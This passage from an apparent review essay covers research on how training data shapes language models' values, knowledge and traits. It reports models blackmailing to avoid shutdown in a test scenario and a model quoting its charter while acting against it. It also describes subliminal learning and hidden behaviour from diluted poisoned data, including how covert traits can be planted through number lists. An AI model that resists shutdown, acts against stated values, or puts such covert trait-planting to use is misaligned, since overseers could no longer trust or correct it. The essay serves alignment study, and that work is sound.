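The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, since both found an effect in the same direction on the one kind of test they share. OpenAI found no consistent effect in chats and agent tasks, which Tice and colleagues didn't test. Perhaps the documents had little effect in either model beyond questions like the ones they were written for. The weak results from fiction also fit this explanation.

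The smaller gap on the shared questions still needs explaining. The amount of text is probably not the reason, since 500 million tokens near the end of training were enough in the smaller model. There might be a ceiling effect, because a model that rarely chooses the misaligned action can't improve by 36 percentage points. Reasoning could matter too, because a model that thinks before it answers can work out what is wrong with an option, while a model that answers at once may depend more on how similar stories ended.

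Reinforcement learning is the most worrying possible explanation, because developers now do so much of it. OpenAI reports that the effects of the documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, and that scores on most chat tests rose during it regardless of which documents a copy had been trained on. The lack of safety training may also have mattered. OpenAI omitted it to isolate the effect of the documents, but in the smaller models the good examples may have built on the effects of safety training. The studies differ in too many ways to choose between these explanations. Putting the 6.9-billion-weight models through reasoning training would help, as would giving OpenAI's three copies the same safety examples.

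Both studies also found that training on documents about misaligned AIs can sometimes leave a model better behaved. OpenAI suggests that these documents make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that later training corrects them more efficiently. If so, the subject of a document can matter more than the conduct it describes, and deleting such documents may not improve a model.

### Reasons, stories and contrary examples

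Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that follow it. In a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

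These gains also lasted through reinforcement learning, but it rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct mathematics and code, so the two results are compatible. The documents' effects may last through later training that rewards similar behaviour and fade during training that rewards unrelated skills.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on its pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover. Claude Sonnet 4's safety training had consisted mostly of chats, but the test scenarios read like a thriller and gave it control of tools. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was drawing on a broader idea of how AIs in stories behave.

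However, their most efficient remedy was a set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these chats reduced misaligned behaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test scenarios. The document-based training can therefore fill the gap, but so can ordinary fine-tuning if the examples explain the reasons for good conduct.

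*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily later examples override such documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments where both kinds of dispatcher would choose the same crew, and tested them on assignments where the two would choose differently.

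After training on 190 million tokens of documents, a model with about 110 billion weights followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if the documents were about the charter, and picked the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time if they were about profit. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent, or fewer than 100,000 tokens) with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut the charter model's rate to 13 per cent and the profit model's to 46 per cent.

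The charter model could still recite the charter in conversation and expressed a preference for following it. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew. Both models had clearly learned from the documents, but what they learned didn't determine how they acted.

The documents had more influence on matters that fine-tuning did not cover. Two of the charter's seven clauses never appeared in fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, training on documents about it beforehand raised compliance with those two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 per cent in one with 27 billion weights. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions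 only once and think AI companies may have better methods, but the sensitivity to contrary examples appeared across several model sizes and amounts of text.

### Values from the first token

Midtraining comes late, so these experiments could underestimate the effect of early text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late exposure to the same material. The researchers took about 10 per cent of the documents in a pretraining corpus, with half the tokens from harmful text and half from harmless text. They had a model add a short first-person comment to each document, written in line with a constitution. The comments average 53 tokens, so together they add only about half a per cent to the corpus. One 3-billion-weight model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only at the end.

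The early comments were better at instilling values. The model trained on them throughout pretraining followed the constitution more closely and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the model trained on them at the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did a model never trained on them. Late comments were at least as good as early ones at making models under attack refuse harmful requests.

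On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in the 3-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion. This is encouraging for the method, but two results can't establish a trend, and it is unclear whether the larger model or the longer training caused the increase. The researchers also measured the models' values from the probabilities they assigned to fixed answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

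It isn't clear why timing mattered here but hardly mattered in Tice and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that their documents describe explicitly what AIs do in the tested situations, which a model can learn quickly. A comment on an ordinary web page gives only indirect evidence of how its author would act elsewhere, so a model may need to see millions of such comments in varied contexts before it generalises.

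Even the values learned early depended on later training. On the moral dilemmas, models with early comments had an advantage only when the post-training answers resembled the comments in content and voice. Minder and colleagues call this "persona binding", because post-training has to connect the assistant to the character in the comments. Further training on chemistry material weakened every model's values, but the models with early comments kept their advantage. Mixing in some of the old safety examples, at 5 per cent of the chemistry data, restored most of what was lost.

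One experiment separated the effects of pretraining and post-training by removing every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then checking whether the model still cited it. A model with early comments did so at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average, while a model without them never did. So some content passed from pretraining to the assistant without being reinforced in post-training.

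Minder and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. They used only one kind of post-training, with 300,000 single-turn conversations and no reinforcement learning. Even then, the model without early comments learned to cite the constitution when fine-tuning included examples. Training on Anthropic's three million tokens of ethical advice also greatly changed the behavior of a model that had already finished pretraining.

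### Leaving knowledge out

Removal looks more promising for knowledge. Developers who release a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune it, so some don't want the model to know certain dangerous facts. They can filter those facts out of the pretraining text, or train the finished model to "unlearn" them. RMU, a common unlearning method, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted topic towards a random vector while penalizing changes to its activations on other topics.

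O'Brien and colleagues made the main case for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They found that it was harder to teach the filtered material to models that had never seen it than to models with safeguards added after pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found the same with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, whether the researchers removed whole documents or only individual tokens. Larger models relearned the material more easily in either case, but the advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with model size. A survey of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), calls unlearning's poor robustness a persistent problem and suggests that tamper resistance might work better if developers built it in during pretraining.

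Because filters always miss some unwanted text, *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of learning about the unwanted topic throughout pretraining. The resulting models were considerably harder to retrain than models made with filtering alone or with unlearning after pretraining, and they lost little of their other abilities.

The usual explanation is that a filtered model has to learn the material from scratch, while unlearning mostly hides knowledge that a little training can bring back, as in the studies of relearning after apparent forgetting. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that the missing information made the filtered models robust, since a model can lack a set of documents and still have related knowledge that makes their content easy to learn.

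Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it finds elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing facts when these were in the prompt, for instance in web search results. Filters also miss anything that their list of things to remove doesn't cover, as happened with the facts about the 1930s and 1940s that reached talkie.

These results are the best support so far for the argument that there is a permanent limit, at least for knowledge. Bringing back a fact that a model has learned takes much less effort than teaching it one that was never in its text. But enough new text can still teach a filtered model what its developers left out.

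### Filters that leave the trait behind

Filtering works less well for traits than for facts. Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models come from pretraining and fine-tuning together, and that reinforcement learning contributes little to them. Deleting the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove it, and in June 2026 the same team published a study of why.

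Google DeepMind studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, sometimes blackmailed people in a contrived scenario, and expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. The researchers fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo project and changed only which model had written the answers. The date confusion and blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but were largely absent when the researchers used the answers Olmo had been trained on.

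The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. The date confusion disappeared when they replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, but hardly changed when they dropped the prompts entirely. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

When examples are dropped, the model has to rely on those that remain. More than 9,000 answers in Gemini's manner were still there, and apparently a model could infer from them how Gemini would treat a date. Olmo's answers gave it direct evidence of different behaviour. This is consistent with the case of the invented shipping company, where a 2 per cent share of contrary examples had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents, and with the finding that adding good stories about AI works better than removing bad ones.

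The researchers aren't sure how the trait survives filtering. The remaining answers might contain milder versions of it that no filter detected, or the model might infer a whole character from them, in line with the persona selection model. The traits also behaved differently from one another, which is evidence against the model learning them all together as a single "Gemini" character. Changing the author of the answers had little effect on the distress, but the distress fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts.

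### Traits in lists of numbers

A model can pick up a trait from training examples that have no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, researchers prompt one model, the teacher, to love owls and have it write lists such as "285, 574, 384". They check that the lists contain only numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls much more often than before.

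According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or solutions to mathematics problems. Misalignment passes to the student in the same way, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations such as 666. The summary of *Subliminal Learning* reports that the effect occurs only if teacher and student share a base model. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls, since any capable model should be able to learn from such a message.

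A short calculation explains why shared weights matter. Suppose fine-tuning has shifted a teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$ from those of the student. On any input, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where the table $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

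$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Now suppose the teacher's own shift was a small step that lowered its loss $L$ on the answer "owl", so that $\Delta = -\varepsilon\nabla L$. The student's step changes the same loss by

$$\nabla L\cdot\Delta_S = -\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\,\nabla L\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

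Imitating the teacher's numbers makes "owl" more likely, or at worst leaves it unchanged. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's no longer comes from $\Delta$ alone, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only small steps, and it doesn't directly apply to a teacher that is more likely to say "owl" because of its prompt. A prompt doesn't change any weights, though it may change the outputs in a similar way.

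This restriction is why Google DeepMind doesn't think subliminal learning caused the traits in its own study. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and the traits passed between them anyway.

In November 2026, Long and Paulo showed in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* that subliminal learning doesn't need a teacher. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on nearly 20,000 replies made of random numbers from 0 to 999. For each number, they estimated whether training on it would make the model more or less likely to name the elephant as its favourite animal. The estimate uses a product of gradients, much like the one used to trace social reasoning to its source documents. They then trained a new copy on the same replies but left 27 per cent of the numbers out of the loss, so the model still received those numbers as input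 but didn't learn to predict them.

The original model named the elephant as its favourite animal 17 per cent of the time. When Long and Paulo left out the numbers that worked most strongly against the elephant, the rate rose to 80 per cent. When they left out the numbers that worked most strongly in its favour, the rate fell almost to zero. Leaving out random numbers made almost no difference. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2 to 54 per cent, but snakes and orangutans never got above about 8 per cent.

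The numbers were random, so the preference must have come from the choice of which ones to leave out. That choice can encode far more than the 4.1 bits needed to name one of the 17 animals in the experiment. If each reply had ten numbers, there were about 200,000 in total, and picking 27 per cent of them could encode up to 21 kilobytes.

No reader could find that information in the lists, however. The numbers that raise the rate for elephants differ between models, even between models trained with the same recipe but a different random start or order of data, and they change during training. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers using the original model instead of one already trained on the lists, the rate for elephants rose only to between 25 and 28 per cent. Their note is preliminary, and they don't know why the method works, but it suggests that a number's influence depends on the particular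 weights of the model being trained.

This is a problem for any account that predicts a model's behaviour from the visible content of its training text. Step 2 of the argument for a permanent limit is that a model is tied to the content of its text, but lists of random numbers contain nothing about elephants. The model already knew about elephants from pretraining, and the numbers only changed how often it mentioned them, so a defender could still call it "tied" in the loosest sense. But a developer who tried to control the model by reading and editing the lists would have found no mention of elephants to remove.

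Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "subliminal effects" more broadly, for any dataset that seems to teach one thing but causes a large, unexpected change elsewhere, including the insecure code that made models praise dictators. The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that some harmful examples did almost nothing when a small model trained on them alone, but produced hidden bad behaviour once the researchers added clean examples for contrast. A developer who tested only the harmful examples would have concluded that they were safe.
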